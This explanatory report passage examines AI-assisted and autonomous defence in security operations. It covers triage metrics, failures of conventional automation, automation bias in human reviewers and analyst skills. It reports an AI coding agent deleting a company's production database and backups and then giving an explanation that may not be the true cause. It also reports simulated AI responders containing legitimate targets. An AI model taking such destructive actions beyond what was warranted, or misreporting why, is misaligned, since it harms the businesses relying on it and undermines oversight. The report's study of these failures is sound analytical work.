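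Some disagreements were over what counts as malicious. In four of the seven cases that the Companion called malicious and the analyst called benign, a firewall had already dropped incoming traffic that matched a malware signature. The Companion gave more weight to the signature, while the analyst gave more weight to the block. The researchers counted only one of the seven as a clear error by the Companion, the case of the malware on the linked page.

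The top row of the table is harder to interpret. Analysts agreed with all 38 benign verdicts, which may mean that the Companion was right every time, or that analysts stopped looking once they had read a reassuring report. They saw the Companion's reasoning before reaching their own verdict, so their judgments were not independent. Nobody reinvestigated the tickets afterwards, so an attack that both the Companion and the analyst missed would count as agreement in this row.

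A little arithmetic shows how far apart agreement and accuracy can be. In Moosmann and colleagues' test, analysts got 83% of verdicts right. A perfect AI would have agreed with those analysts only 83% of the time, because it would have disagreed whenever they were wrong. Now suppose an AI is also right 83% of the time and errs independently of the analysts. With two possible verdicts, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

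0.83 × 0.83 + 0.17 × 0.17 = 0.72, or 72%

If the analysts instead accept whatever the AI tells them, agreement rises to 100% and their accuracy becomes the same as the AI's. A SOC whose analysts check the AI's work least can therefore have the highest agreement score.

When attacks are rare, agreement with analysts is a misleading measure of how well software triages alerts. If only 1% of alerts are real attacks and analysts label every alert correctly, software that closes every alert as harmless agrees with them 99% of the time and finds no attacks. A useful test needs cases with known answers, including enough real attacks to measure how often the software misses them. The Cloud Security Alliance's prepared scenarios had known answers, but there were only two of them.

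### Finding and patching flaws without people

AI working without people has had its clearest success in a related task, finding and repairing software flaws. In the 2025 final of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) AI Cyber Challenge, the finalists' systems had to find and fix 63 flaws that the organisers had planted in real open-source software, with no human intervention. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) reports that the systems found 54 of the 63 and produced accepted patches for 68% of those they found. They also found 18 previously unknown real flaws and patched 11. The average cost was about $152 per competition task.

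At that price, a software company could afford to check far more of its code than it could by hiring people. But the result doesn't transfer easily to containing a live intrusion, because a patch can be tested before anyone relies on it. If an input crashes the program, the system can apply the patch, try the input again, and run the program's other tests to see whether anything else broke. If the patch fails, the system can discard it and write another without customers noticing.

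An agent deciding whether to isolate a payroll server has no equivalent test, because isolating the server won't show whether the intrusion was real. Its evidence may be incomplete, and the intruder may have deleted some of it, yet a wrong decision harms the business immediately. An intruder can also switch to another account after losing the first, whereas the code in the competition didn't change while the systems worked on it.

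Tests matter because an LLM's unaided judgement can be fragile. Ghanem cites an experiment in which researchers asked GPT-4 whether pieces of code were vulnerable. Renaming things in the code changed its answer in about one case in six, and adding unrelated library functions changed it in about one in four. Newer models may be steadier, but a system that can run its patch and see the result depends much less on the model being right the first time. Some defensive work allows such tests. For example, an agent that writes a detection rule can run it on last month's logs before anyone switches it on.

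### Whether to let AI act alone, and who already does

In May 2026 Ndichu and colleagues concluded that the evidence they surveyed "does not yet support fully autonomous AI decision-making for security-critical SOC operations". Only a small number of the 87 core studies they reviewed, which date from 2015 onwards, tested a system in a working SOC. Part of the problem is that no public dataset in the review combines real analysts' verdicts with their investigation steps and enough history to test how well a system ranks alerts. The largest collection of real alerts in the review, Microsoft's GUIDE, has 1.6 million alerts with triage labels but no records of how the analysts investigated.

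This judgement reflects a lack of evidence, because few of the studies counted a system's mistakes when it made such decisions alone. They therefore can't show that autonomous systems fail either. The review's search also ended in early April 2026, before the Companion reached the university's other analysts.

The later studies do little to change this judgement. The Companion is good field evidence for AI that assists analysts, but it ran on small models inside the SOC and could not take action itself. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations. Most valued LLMs for repetitive work such as writing reports and summarising threat intelligence, but a majority rejected them for detection and incident analysis. They worried that relying on LLMs would shift the problem from false alarms to missed attacks.

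These are opinions from interviews held between January 2025 and April 2026, and the earliest interviews predate much better models. The practitioners blamed the models less than their own SOCs' lack of readiness and people's tendency to over-rely on the output, neither of which a better model would fix. They were still strongly willing to adopt LLMs because they felt competitors left them little choice.

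Some companies already let AI close cases on its own. Sophos, which provides managed detection and response to more than 60,000 customers, says autonomous functions review, resolve and close over half of its cases. Aaron Bugal, a security executive at the company, told the technology magazine PCQuest that several systems assess each case and that uncertain cases may go to a senior analyst. Some protective measures, such as blocking a user from opening new sessions, can start before the investigation ends. Bugal advises customers to review an autonomous system's decisions especially closely for the first 90 to 180 days.

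The Sophos figure is the vendor's own. It counts closed cases, whether or not they were closed correctly, and closing a harmless case is a much smaller step than shutting down a server. It also covers only one provider's workload, so it can't show what share of organisations let AI act without approval. More generally, *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break* (Nath, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a limited empirical understanding of how practitioners use and adopt LLM tools.

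Asking organisations directly may not give a reliable share either. A company that uses Microsoft's attack disruption with its devices set to "semi" may believe that a person approves every containment, so it would probably answer no if asked whether its tools contain threats without approval.

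## When automated defence takes the wrong action

Software that acts to contain threats without waiting for approval will sometimes act on the wrong target. Analysts do too, but an analyst's mistake usually has a limited effect. Suppose the night-shift analyst at the payroll company mistakes a remote-support program for an intruder's tool and isolates a clerk's laptop. The clerk phones the help desk, someone asks the analyst about it, and the analyst releases the laptop. If software makes the same mistake, it can isolate every laptop that has the program before the first call reaches the help desk.

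An automated error can also disable the tools that staff need to reverse it. IT staff may rely on that same remote-support program to repair laptops. If the defence software also isolates the server that checks administrators' passwords, nobody can sign in to release anything. A milder case occurred in April 2026, when Microsoft's Windows updates began blocking a driver (a low-level program) with a serious security flaw. Several backup products used the driver, and iTnews' *Defender yanks root certs as Windows updates blocks backups* (2026) reports that their customers had trouble opening or restoring from backups, which companies use to recover from attacks.

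It may also be hard to find out why the software acted. Investigators can question an analyst or look up a fixed rule. An AI agent's log records its actions, and the agent can explain them on request, but a language model also generates that explanation, which may not give the real cause. When several automated systems act on one another's output, there may be nobody who understands the whole sequence.

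### CrowdStrike's faulty update, July 2024

The largest documented failure of defensive software came from CrowdStrike's endpoint tool, Falcon. Falcon runs a program called a sensor on each machine, and CrowdStrike regularly sends the sensor new patterns of suspicious behaviour to look for. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to a feature added in February 2024 to detect attacks that abuse the channels Windows programs use to exchange data.

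The feature's definition listed 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values. The mismatch did no harm at first, because the early patterns accepted anything in the 21st field, so the sensor never had to read it. On 19 July, CrowdStrike sent a pattern that required a specific value there. The program that checked new patterns was also written for 21 inputs, so it passed this one. Sensors then tried to read a value beyond the end of the list, and Windows crashed.

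| Date in 2024 | What happened |
|---|---|
| February | CrowdStrike releases the sensor version with the mismatch |
| 5 March to 24 April | Four pattern updates for the new feature work normally |
| 19 July, 04:09 UTC | CrowdStrike releases the faulty update |
| 19 July, 05:27 UTC | CrowdStrike withdraws it |
| 22 July | CrowdStrike introduces automated repair |
| 24 July | More than 97% of Windows sensors are online |
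| 29 July | About 99% are online |

These times come from CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), which compares the number of sensors online with the number a week before the update. The number online normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so the last figure is close to a full recovery.

The CrowdStrike update was available for only 78 minutes but hit 8.5 million Windows devices, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CrowdStrike Shares How a Rapid Response Content Update Caused Global Outage* (2024). It disrupted organisations including airlines, banks, media companies and healthcare providers.

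Withdrawing the update protected machines that had not yet received it, but did not repair the others. Many of those kept crashing and restarting, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*, so they could not reliably download a correction. At first, staff had to repair machines by hand. The sensor loads early in Windows startup to catch malware that also starts early, and this probably made recovery harder by leaving little time for a repair before the next crash.

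### The Entra lockouts, April 2025

Many companies use Microsoft's Entra ID service to sign their staff in. On 18 April 2025, Microsoft discovered that it had been storing some users' refresh tokens, which keep a person signed in without another password check, in its internal logs. The logs should have contained only information about the tokens. Microsoft corrected the logging and cancelled the tokens as a precaution.

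Cancelling them set off false alerts that users' passwords might have leaked. *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025), a blog post by an administrator who was himself locked out, reproduces Microsoft's notice to customers. A Microsoft spokesperson also confirmed the false alerts in *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts* (TechRadar, 2025).

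Such alerts can lock users out indirectly, because Entra uses them to rate how risky an account is, and companies can set it to block risky accounts automatically. One administrator quoted by TechRadar saw users' risk rise from zero to high with no other sign of trouble. Microsoft's staff had only meant to cancel some tokens, and the customers had written their blocking rules long before, so nobody had looked at these accounts and decided to lock them.

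The administrators had to work out the cause themselves. The blogger found in his audit log that MACE Credential Revocation, a component he had never heard of, had acted on his account at 05:01 UTC on Saturday 19 April. In its notice, Microsoft dated the alerts to Sunday 20 April and did not mention the component. The service's public status page showed no problem, and TechRadar reports that Microsoft's support staff gave customers different explanations, including a regional outage.

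This error was much easier to reverse than CrowdStrike's, since a locked-out user could regain access by resetting the password. The total damage is unknown. The blogger lost access to one account, and other administrators each reported several lockouts. Microsoft gave no count and doesn't appear to have published a full post-mortem.

### The DigiCert certificates, April 2026

In the third case, the software removed something harmless from customers' machines. Windows relies on root certificates, files that let it check whether a website or program comes from its claimed source. DigiCert, which issues certificates, had revoked 60 certificates used to sign software after a security incident. Some of them had been used to disguise malware.

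Microsoft added a detection for malicious certificates to Defender on 30 April. The detection was too broad and also matched two of DigiCert's legitimate root certificates (Underhill, 2026, *Microsoft Defender Bug Triggers False Malware Alerts for DigiCert Certificates*). Defender labelled them a Trojan (malware disguised as something harmless) and removed them from some machines. The removal could have stopped those machines from verifying secure connections and signed programs, according to a government security team's alert, *Microsoft Defender mistakenly flags DigiCert Root Certificates as malware* (2026).

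A later Defender update restored the certificates. Microsoft could send the repair the same way it had sent the error because the machines were still running. But people at some organisations had already mistaken the alerts for a real infection and ordered whole systems to be rebuilt. This did more damage than the software had, because the update could not recover the time spent rebuilding.

### From conventional automation to AI

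All three were failures of conventional automation. CrowdStrike says the patterns in its update were separate from the sensor's AI, and an input mismatch of this kind can crash any software. The available accounts attribute one of the other two failures to a side effect of cancelling tokens and the other to an overly broad detection. None of the accounts attributes a failure to an AI system misjudging evidence.

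These cases still matter for AI-native defence because an AI agent that contains threats needs similar privileges over many machines. Its errors could spread as widely, and a machine it disconnects may be as hard to reach. But we can't infer from the cases how often an AI agent would choose the wrong action. An agent that examines each alert separately might recognise a legitimate certificate that a fixed rule would misjudge. However, if a provider runs the same model for all its customers, the model's blind spots may affect all of them.

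There appears to be no well-documented public case yet of an AI security agent wrongly containing or changing a live system. This is only weak evidence that such errors are rare, because a company has little reason to announce that software isolated a few laptops by mistake, and it may not know whether a fixed rule or a model was responsible.

The nearest well-known case involves an AI programming agent, not a defensive one. According to ITPro's *Agent 009… the nine-second warning*, the agent took nine seconds to delete the entire production database and backups of PocketOS, a US company that makes software for car rental firms. It was working on an assigned task, and no attacker is thought to have been involved. When the founder asked why it had deleted the data, it answered that it had "guessed instead of verifying", though that may not be the real cause. The more useful finding is that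 the agent had permission to delete both the data and the backups.

Simulations provide more direct evidence about judgement. *OpenSec* (2026) tested four AI models as incident responders, each on 40 simulated incidents, and counted how often they contained the wrong target. The table shows three of the four.

| Model | Incidents with any containment | Incidents with at least one wrong containment | Containments that followed a check of trusted evidence about the target |
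|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 39.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 42.9% |

The models that acted less often made mistakes only slightly less often when they did act. In incidents where the model contained something, GPT-5.2 made at least one wrong containment 83% of the time, Gemini 3 77% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 72%. All the models identified the real threat when they acted, so their main error was containing other things as well.

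These rates probably overstate the risk from a current commercial product. The models date from 2025, and their instructions listed every containment tool with examples, which may have made them more likely to use the tools. The rates also can't be compared with the 99% precision that Microsoft reports for attack disruption, because the rates measure the share of incidents with any error, not the share of actions that were wrong. Still, a model that can find the intruder may take more containment actions than it should. Attackers can also try to mislead an AI defender through the data it reads.

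### Twenty wrong containments a day

Even a low error rate produces many errors at scale. If a large organisation's software makes 2,000 automatic containments a day and 1% are wrong, it disrupts 20 legitimate users or systems every day. The harm depends on which ones are affected and how long it takes to release them. The table gives the working hours lost each day, assuming that a laptop has one user, 500 people need the server, and none of them can work until the machine is released.

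| Wrongly contained | Released after 15 minutes | Released after 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 20 laptops | 5 hours lost | 160 hours lost |
| 19 laptops and one server | 130 hours lost | 4,152 hours lost |

All four cases have the same error rate, but the worst does about 830 times as much damage as the best. A company may therefore reduce the damage more with a quick release process, or by keeping the software away from a few important servers, than by halving the error rate.

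Errors can also cluster, which a daily average doesn't show. At a 1% error rate, the software makes 7,300 wrong containments a year. If there are 20 a day and each takes ten minutes to check and undo, one person can handle a day's errors in under four hours. If one bad detection causes all 7,300 in an afternoon, checking and undoing them takes over 1,200 hours, or about 20 days for a team of ten who each work six productive hours a day. In both cases, the software is 99% accurate over the year. Analysts who work separately are unlikely to make thousands of identical mistakes in an afternoon, but automated systems sometimes fail this way, as CrowdStrike's did.

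### The damage from waiting

Requiring approval for every containment would prevent some of these errors, but it would also give real intruders more time. In the same example, 1,980 of the 2,000 daily containments are correct. If each review takes five minutes, a team of ten can review 720 a day. The other 1,280 would still be waiting at the end of the day, and about 1,267 of them would involve real threats. Some of these threats would be minor, but others would have spread, since the average breakout time is 29 minutes. The act-or-wait rule described earlier compares these losses for each type of system.

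Approval also doesn't guarantee that anyone has checked what an action will break. In November 2026, outages hit several large US banks and an internal communications system at the National Security Agency. Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, reports that a spokesperson for US Senator Mark Warner's team linked the outages to badly installed security patches. AI tools were finding software flaws faster than IT teams could test the fixes. One software executive told Forlini that the person who approves a patch sees a recommendation but not the systems the patch affects.

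Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance defended the rush to patch because attackers can exploit known flaws while a company is still testing. He compared it to closing a cracked bridge for repairs, which disrupts traffic but is better than letting the bridge collapse. The comparison is fair if the flaws are serious, but Forlini leaves open whether the AI tools overstated some of them. If they did, companies may have risked a hurried patch for little benefit.

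### Four partial remedies

Staged rollout means sending a change to a small group of machines first and widening the release only if they keep working. CrowdStrike adopted it for pattern updates after July 2024, with a waiting period at each stage, and gave customers control over when and where they receive updates. If the company had sent the faulty pattern to 1% of the affected machines and stopped there, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. However, the last group gets its protection late, which matters when the update covers an attack already under way.

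Some faults stay hidden during a staged rollout. CrowdStrike already released new sensor versions in stages, starting with its own staff and early adopters, but the version with the input mismatch got through because nothing had yet triggered the crash. Microsoft had a similar failure with a fix for servers that carry Microsoft 365 traffic. It released the fix gradually from July 2026, and the fix ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble, according to ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026). On 12 November, heavy traffic and reduced server capacity exposed a defect in the fix, and many customers lost access to their email. Microsoft ruled out a cyberattack and the use of AI tools, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026).

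Staged rollout can help with a new AI model or a change in its instructions, but not with an agent's decision to isolate one server at 02:00. A rate limit can restrict such decisions as they happen. The organisation in the example averages about 83 containments an hour, so it might set the software to stop after 200 in any hour and call a person. The bad detection would then isolate 200 machines instead of 7,300, if the person recognises the error before allowing more. But a real ransomware attack can also hit more than 200 machines in an hour, and the limit would then delay containment of the rest. It would also not stop 20 errors spread over a day.

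An exclusion list names the systems and accounts that are exempt from automatic containment. The best candidates are those that many people depend on and those that staff need to undo a mistake, such as the sign-in servers, the backup system and an emergency administrator account. Intruders want these too, and automatic containment won't stop them there, which is a good reason to keep the list short and send alerts from anything on it straight to a person. The list also goes out of date as systems change.

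Tested rollback means having a way to undo an action and trying it before an emergency. CrowdStrike promised to add rollback tests for its updates, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. The test has to cover undoing the action's effects as well as the command itself. CrowdStrike withdrew its update in 78 minutes, but recovery took days. To test rollback of automatic containment, a company could isolate a spare server and time how long the night shift takes to restore it.

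Rollback is harder when a fault comes to light long after the change that introduced it. In the November outage, Microsoft's usual tools could not quickly reverse a months-old defect, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*. Waiting traffic overwhelmed the servers that came back online, and they failed again. Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026) reports that a separate mechanism for limiting the spread also failed, and that Microsoft now plans to divide its systems into smaller failure zones.

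Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) lists Defender and Intune, a tool for managing company devices remotely, among the affected services. A company that relied on either to release a wrongly isolated server might have needed another way to do it that day.

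## Whether human reviewers catch the machine's errors

A common remedy for such mistakes is to have a person approve or reject each of the software's recommendations. The cost rule for containment allowed for a reviewer who approves some false alarms and rejects some real threats, but it used invented error rates. Experiments that deliberately give people wrong AI advice provide better evidence of how often reviewers make mistakes, though very few have involved security analysts.

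### Why reviewers stop checking

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking, produces two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, for example by approving the isolation of a healthy server. In an error of omission, the person misses a problem that the machine didn't flag. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI systems that audit software, takes this distinction from research on human operators. In a SOC, errors of omission are harder to discover, because people report a server that has gone offline but not an intruder whose alert an analyst has closed.

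People follow wrong advice because they overlook signs of an error or think the machine's judgement is better than their own, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review written for governments. The review describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI-suggested labels. They corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes when a correction took extra work, and also when they had a favourable view of AI. An analyst at an approval gate is in a similar position, because approving takes one click, but after a refusal the analyst has to work out what to do instead.

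Approval can also become a habit. Suppose software's containment decisions are right 99% of the time, as Microsoft says of attack disruption, and a proper check takes five minutes. A reviewer who checked every decision would work for more than eight hours on average to find one error, so skipping a check would nearly always seem harmless. Ghanem cites a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which found this complacency in experts as well as novices and reported that training and instructions did little to prevent it. In Security Management's *The Authority Gap*, Steve Tidwell, a threat manager in the aerospace and defence industry, calls people who review fast-moving AI agents a "rubber stamp". He offers no data, but the arithmetic above makes his view plausible.

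SOC analysts often work under time pressure, which may also increase automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on AI advice in pathology, notes that earlier studies disagree about whether time limits have this effect, and suggests that it may depend on the task.

A reviewer may also lose situational awareness, which is current knowledge of what is happening across the systems. Analysts at the university SOC had handled so many tickets about Cloudflare tunnels that they knew students often set them up. If software closed all those tickets, new analysts would not learn what is normal on that network and would have little to check the software's verdicts against.

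In her classic paper "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers of highly automated industrial plants automate the tasks they understand well and leave operators the hardest ones. As Ghanem summarises her point, the better the automation works, the less practice people have had when they need to take over. In a SOC, an analyst who hasn't read a raw log for weeks might have to investigate an intrusion the AI could not classify. This is an argument by analogy, and nobody appears to have measured the effect in a SOC.

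### A trial with planted errors

The most useful experiment on security analysts comes from Microsoft, which tested its own AI agent for sorting reports of phishing (emails that try to trick people into revealing a password or opening malware). For *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) recruited 167 professional analysts from outside the company. Each judged 25 real emails that Microsoft employees had reported, and was paid more for speed and accuracy.

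One group of 56 analysts saw the agent's verdict and a short explanation for each email, and a control group of 52 worked without AI. A third group got the emails in the agent's order, with those it classified as malicious first, but did not know an AI was involved.

The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono planted some errors. Each analyst's queue included one harmless email with a "malicious" verdict and one malicious email with a "harmless" verdict. Their explanations came from similar emails and didn't obviously contradict the evidence. Analysts who saw the verdicts also learned that roughly 80% of "malicious" verdicts and 95% of "harmless" ones were correct.

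| Email | Agent's verdict | Wrong answers with the agent | Wrong answers in the control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Malicious | 12% | 18% |
| Harmless | Harmless | 14% | 35% |
| Harmless | Malicious (planted error) | 54% | 48% |
| Malicious | Harmless (planted error) | 46% | 17% |

Only the differences in the second and fourth rows are statistically significant. Analysts were nearly three times as likely to miss a malicious email if the agent had called it harmless.

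Analysts still did better overall with the agent. From these rates, an analyst with the agent would get about 21 of the 25 emails right, compared with 17 in the control group. The gain came entirely from false alarms, which fell from about seven to three. Both would catch about four of the five malicious emails, because the agent helped analysts catch the ones it flagged, and this roughly made up for the ones it caused them to miss.

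Bono concludes that analysts don't rubber-stamp the agent's "malicious" verdicts, noting that those with the agent spent 53% more time on malicious emails. The evidence on the planted errors is weaker, since each analyst saw only one of each kind. With groups this small, an observed difference of 6 percentage points is compatible with a true effect anywhere from a fall of about 13 points to a rise of about 25.

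He also concludes that people need not review the emails the agent calls harmless, because they usually agree with it. Microsoft's product already closes those emails without review. But analysts who saw a false "harmless" verdict still caught the malicious email 54% of the time. If the agent called 1,000 emails harmless and was right about 95% of them, 50 would be malicious. At the rates in the table, analysts who saw the verdicts would catch 27 of these and raise about 130 false alarms, while analysts who didn't would catch about 41 and raise about 330. Dropping the review would save the analysts' time but let all 50 through. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much damage a missed email does, which the trial did not measure.

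The 46% figure represents only about 26 people, against about 9 in the control group. The control group also saw its emails in random order, while the others reached the false "harmless" verdict only after five emails that the agent had called malicious, so the order may explain some of the difference. The third group could have helped separate the two effects, but Bono compares only the first two groups on the planted errors.

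Still, if the analysts at the university SOC were as easily led as Bono's, they would have accepted many of the Companion's 38 benign verdicts even if those verdicts had been wrong.

The trial also suggests more realistic numbers for the cost rule. The payment-system example assumed that a reviewer approves containment for 20% of false alarms, but Bono's analysts agreed with 54% of the false "malicious" verdicts. At that rate, the expected saving from review falls from $400,000 to $230,000, which is still more than the $180,000 expected loss from the delay. But the analysts also rejected 12% of the correct "malicious" verdicts. If each wrongly rejected threat led to a $10 million loss, as assumed earlier, a rejection rate of 0.6% would be enough to make acting without review the better choice. A reviewer would probably take more care when deciding whether to shut down a server than when judging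 an email, but a company should still test its reviewers before relying on them to protect its payment system.

### Other evidence on analysts and experts

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) compared four ways of explaining an AI's recommendation about a security alert. Twelve security analysts and twelve graduate students each judged 16 simulated alerts. They were right 65% of the time when they saw only the AI's confidence, 71% with a short written explanation, 78% when they could see what would have changed the recommendation, and 82% with a confidence bar and an explanation they could open. Novices tended to accept the written explanations too readily. Rajhans, who works for the security company Palo Alto Networks, gives no separate error rate for wrong recommendations and had no group without AI, so the trial can't show how much the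 AI misled participants.

There is little other evidence. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) reports that few experiments have examined how trust signals affect analysts' decisions.

Some research outside security suggests automation bias may be a smaller problem for professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that many of the studies with clear automation bias used paid online participants with no stake in the task. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did work that matched their jobs. Bono's participants are a counterexample, since they were professionals doing a familiar task for performance pay.

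People can also trust a machine too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at West Point, the US military academy, with the general public. Both groups followed incorrect AI advice at most 9% of the time, but they rejected correct advice about 45% of the time. An analyst with this habit would refuse many justified containments, leaving intruders on the network. A company that warns its reviewers only about trusting AI too much could make this worse.

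### How errors get past both

The machine and the reviewer may also fail on the same cases. Ghanem describes this with a coincident-failure model, which Eckhardt and Lee developed in 1985 to explain why separately written versions of a program often fail on the same inputs. For each case, the machine has some probability of making an error, and the reviewer has some probability of missing that error. Averaged over all cases, the share of errors that escape both is

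P(escape) = average machine error rate × average reviewer miss rate + covariance

The covariance measures how much the two probabilities rise and fall together. It is zero if the reviewer is no worse on the cases where the machine tends to err. It is positive if the same cases are hard for both, and more errors then escape than expected from the two averages.

Suppose, using invented rates, that the machine errs in 5% of cases. To test the reviewer, the company plants errors in randomly chosen cases, and the reviewer misses 20% of them. If the machine and the reviewer failed independently, 5% × 20% = 1% of cases would end in an uncaught error. But if the reviewer misses 60% of the machine's own errors, 5% × 60% = 3% of cases end that way. The covariance is the difference, 2 percentage points. Ghanem calls 3% ÷ 1% = 3 the coincident-failure ratio, which would be 1 if the failures were independent.

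The next table, again with invented numbers, shows how this could happen. In it, the machine makes all its errors on the hard cases, where the reviewer also does worst.

| | Easy cases | Hard cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cases | 80% | 20% | 100% |
| Machine errs | 0% | 25% | 5% |
| Reviewer misses a planted error | 10% | 60% | 20% |
| Error escapes both | 0% | 15% | 3% |

A reviewer who is right 80% of the time in tests catches only 40% of the errors that matter. If 50 of 1,000 daily cases contained such errors, the reviewer would miss 30 instead of the expected 10.

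Ghanem argues that how a company organises a review can make this worse, because someone who reads the machine's verdict first may adopt its mistake. He hypothesises that the ratio will be higher when reviewers see the verdict before recording their own judgement, and the hypothesis fails if the order makes no difference. The result of Bono's trial is consistent with this, although the trial compared seeing the verdict with never seeing it.

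Ghanem also hypothesises, more broadly, that AI systems which share training data or a model family will fail together when they build, defend and test software. Related studies of AI-written programs support this, but nobody has yet tested it across all three roles, and his article reports no new experiment.

### Making the review more independent

The most direct remedy is to have the analyst reach a verdict before seeing the AI's. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which this reduced over-reliance. But the analyst then has to do the whole investigation, so the AI saves no time. A SOC that can open only 180 of its 1,000 daily alerts could not do this for all of them, but it could for a random sample and for actions that would disrupt the business, such as shutting down payroll.

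Planted test cases show whether reviewers are still checking, and may keep them alert. Ghanem reports that the experts in Parasuraman and Manzey's review became vigilant again when the automation's reliability varied. He also suggests comparing how often reviewers overrule the machine with how often it is wrong. If the machine is wrong 5% of the time and a reviewer approves 100 recommendations in a row, the probability that all 100 were right is about 0.6%.

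A company needs many planted cases to estimate a reviewer's miss rate precisely. If a reviewer misses 4 out of 20, the true rate could plausibly be from about 5% to 40%. With 20 misses out of 100, the range narrows to roughly 12% to 28%. The planted errors must also resemble the machine's own. Otherwise the company in the worked example would measure the 20% miss rate but not the 60% one. To find the 60% rate, someone would have to reinvestigate a sample of approved cases without seeing the earlier verdicts.

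Another remedy is to show reviewers the AI's evidence but not its conclusion. The best test is a fact-checking study from Google DeepMind, *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025). People recruited online checked sentences written by Google's Gemini models, with different amounts of help from an AI fact-checker. The researchers focused on 280 sentences where the fact-checker had low confidence.

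People who saw only the AI fact-checker's search results and quotations were correct 79.3% of the time when its verdict was right, compared with 71.3% for people without help. When its verdict was wrong, they did no worse than people without help (64.0% compared with 61.5%). Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to about 85% when the AI was right, but made people significantly less accurate than the unassisted group when it was wrong.

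As the participants gained practice, their unassisted accuracy across the full set of sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. In this later round, the evidence no longer helped, and adding the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence did harm. Experienced analysts may therefore gain less from the evidence than new ones. They may still want it to save time, as the analysts at the university did once the Companion attached screenshots. *Trusting the Tool* cites research finding that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is much easier than doing the task alone, which may explain why the screenshots were useful.

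Jain and colleagues also had people judge only the sentences the AI was unsure about. The AI alone was right 87.7% of the time. Having people judge the uncertain cases raised this to 89.3%, or 91.3% if they saw the evidence. A SOC could divide its alerts this way, but the researchers combined several people's votes on each sentence, and few SOCs have enough analysts to do that. Nobody would review the AI's confident mistakes, and analysts would get only hard cases, as Bainbridge warned.

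A company can also have a second AI model check the first, but the two may miss the same errors. Even models from different vendors may have learned from much of the same public text. Ghanem cites an experiment in which a majority vote among three AI-written versions of the same program reduced the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. In another experiment, a vote among five versions achieved less than half the improvement that fully independent versions would have.

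A fixed rule can catch errors that a model accepts, because it doesn't depend on the model's judgement. *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools* (2026) tested LLMs that classified network traffic using several analysis tools, some of whose output the researchers had corrupted. The models also received a trust score based on similar traffic. In one version of the system, a model accepted the corrupted answer in 307 cases, even though the score pointed to the right answer each time. In 88% of those cases, the model's explanation cited the score as support for the wrong answer. A fixed rule using the same score never accepted the corrupted answer.

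A human reviewer who read only those explanations would probably have approved the wrong answers, but could have caught many of them by looking at the score. The rule worked because the researchers had a reliable score to base it on. Many triage decisions have no such score, and a rule can't be used to determine whether a customer has just bought the company it is exchanging traffic with. Rules are better suited to narrow checks, such as blocking the isolation of any machine that the asset database lists as a payment server.

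### Where senior analysts would come from

All these remedies need reviewers who could do the investigation themselves. Analysts have traditionally learned to investigate in tier 1, by working through hundreds of mostly harmless alerts. If AI takes over that work, a SOC may spend less on junior staff now but later have no trained analysts to promote.

The shortage would take time to appear. Suppose, for illustration, that a SOC has 20 tier 1 analysts who each stay two years, and one in five then moves up to tier 2. That gives two promotions a year. If AI lets the SOC cut tier 1 to five people, it will eventually produce one new tier 2 analyst every two years. Analysts it has already trained could fill the vacancies for a while, so managers might not notice the shortage until it was too late to train replacements quickly. The SOC could also hire experienced people from elsewhere, unless other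 employers had made the same cut.

The claim that AI will weaken SOC analysts' skills and remove entry-level SOC jobs is a prediction. No published study appears to have measured either effect yet, and the evidence from related fields is mixed. *Automated but Atrophied?* (2025) contrasts students who rely on AI too much with professionals, including security staff, who use it to extend what they can already do. *Trusting the Tool* cites a finding that people who got fluent help from an LLM felt they understood the material well but learned the least. Both papers suggest that the risk is greatest for people who have not yet learned the job.

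The university SOC took a similar precaution by giving the Companion only to analysts its managers considered experienced, all with at least six months in the job, so that they would be less likely to miss its mistakes. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* also quotes an analyst, A2, who said near the end of the study, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." Nobody tested the analysts without the tool, so this dependence doesn't prove that A2 had become worse at the job.

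A2 also made the best case for the opposite view, saying that the Companion reduced the time spent on "the boring procedural tasks so I can analyze better". Copying an address from one browser tab to another teaches an analyst little after the first few weeks. Someone who spends that time working out how an intruder got in could become a better analyst sooner. But managers could just as easily use the time saved to give each analyst more tickets.

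AI may also help train junior analysts. In interviews by Thurner and colleagues, the security chief of a large international company said that an AI training tool had made onboarding much faster, especially at an office in India with high turnover. The tool writes its own exercises, so new staff can't pass by memorising old questions. An engineer at another organisation was pleased that junior analysts now put their questions to an AI system, which freed senior staff for more important work. The juniors get answers faster, but they may learn less of the senior analysts' unwritten knowledge. Neither interviewee had measured whether the new staff became good analysts.

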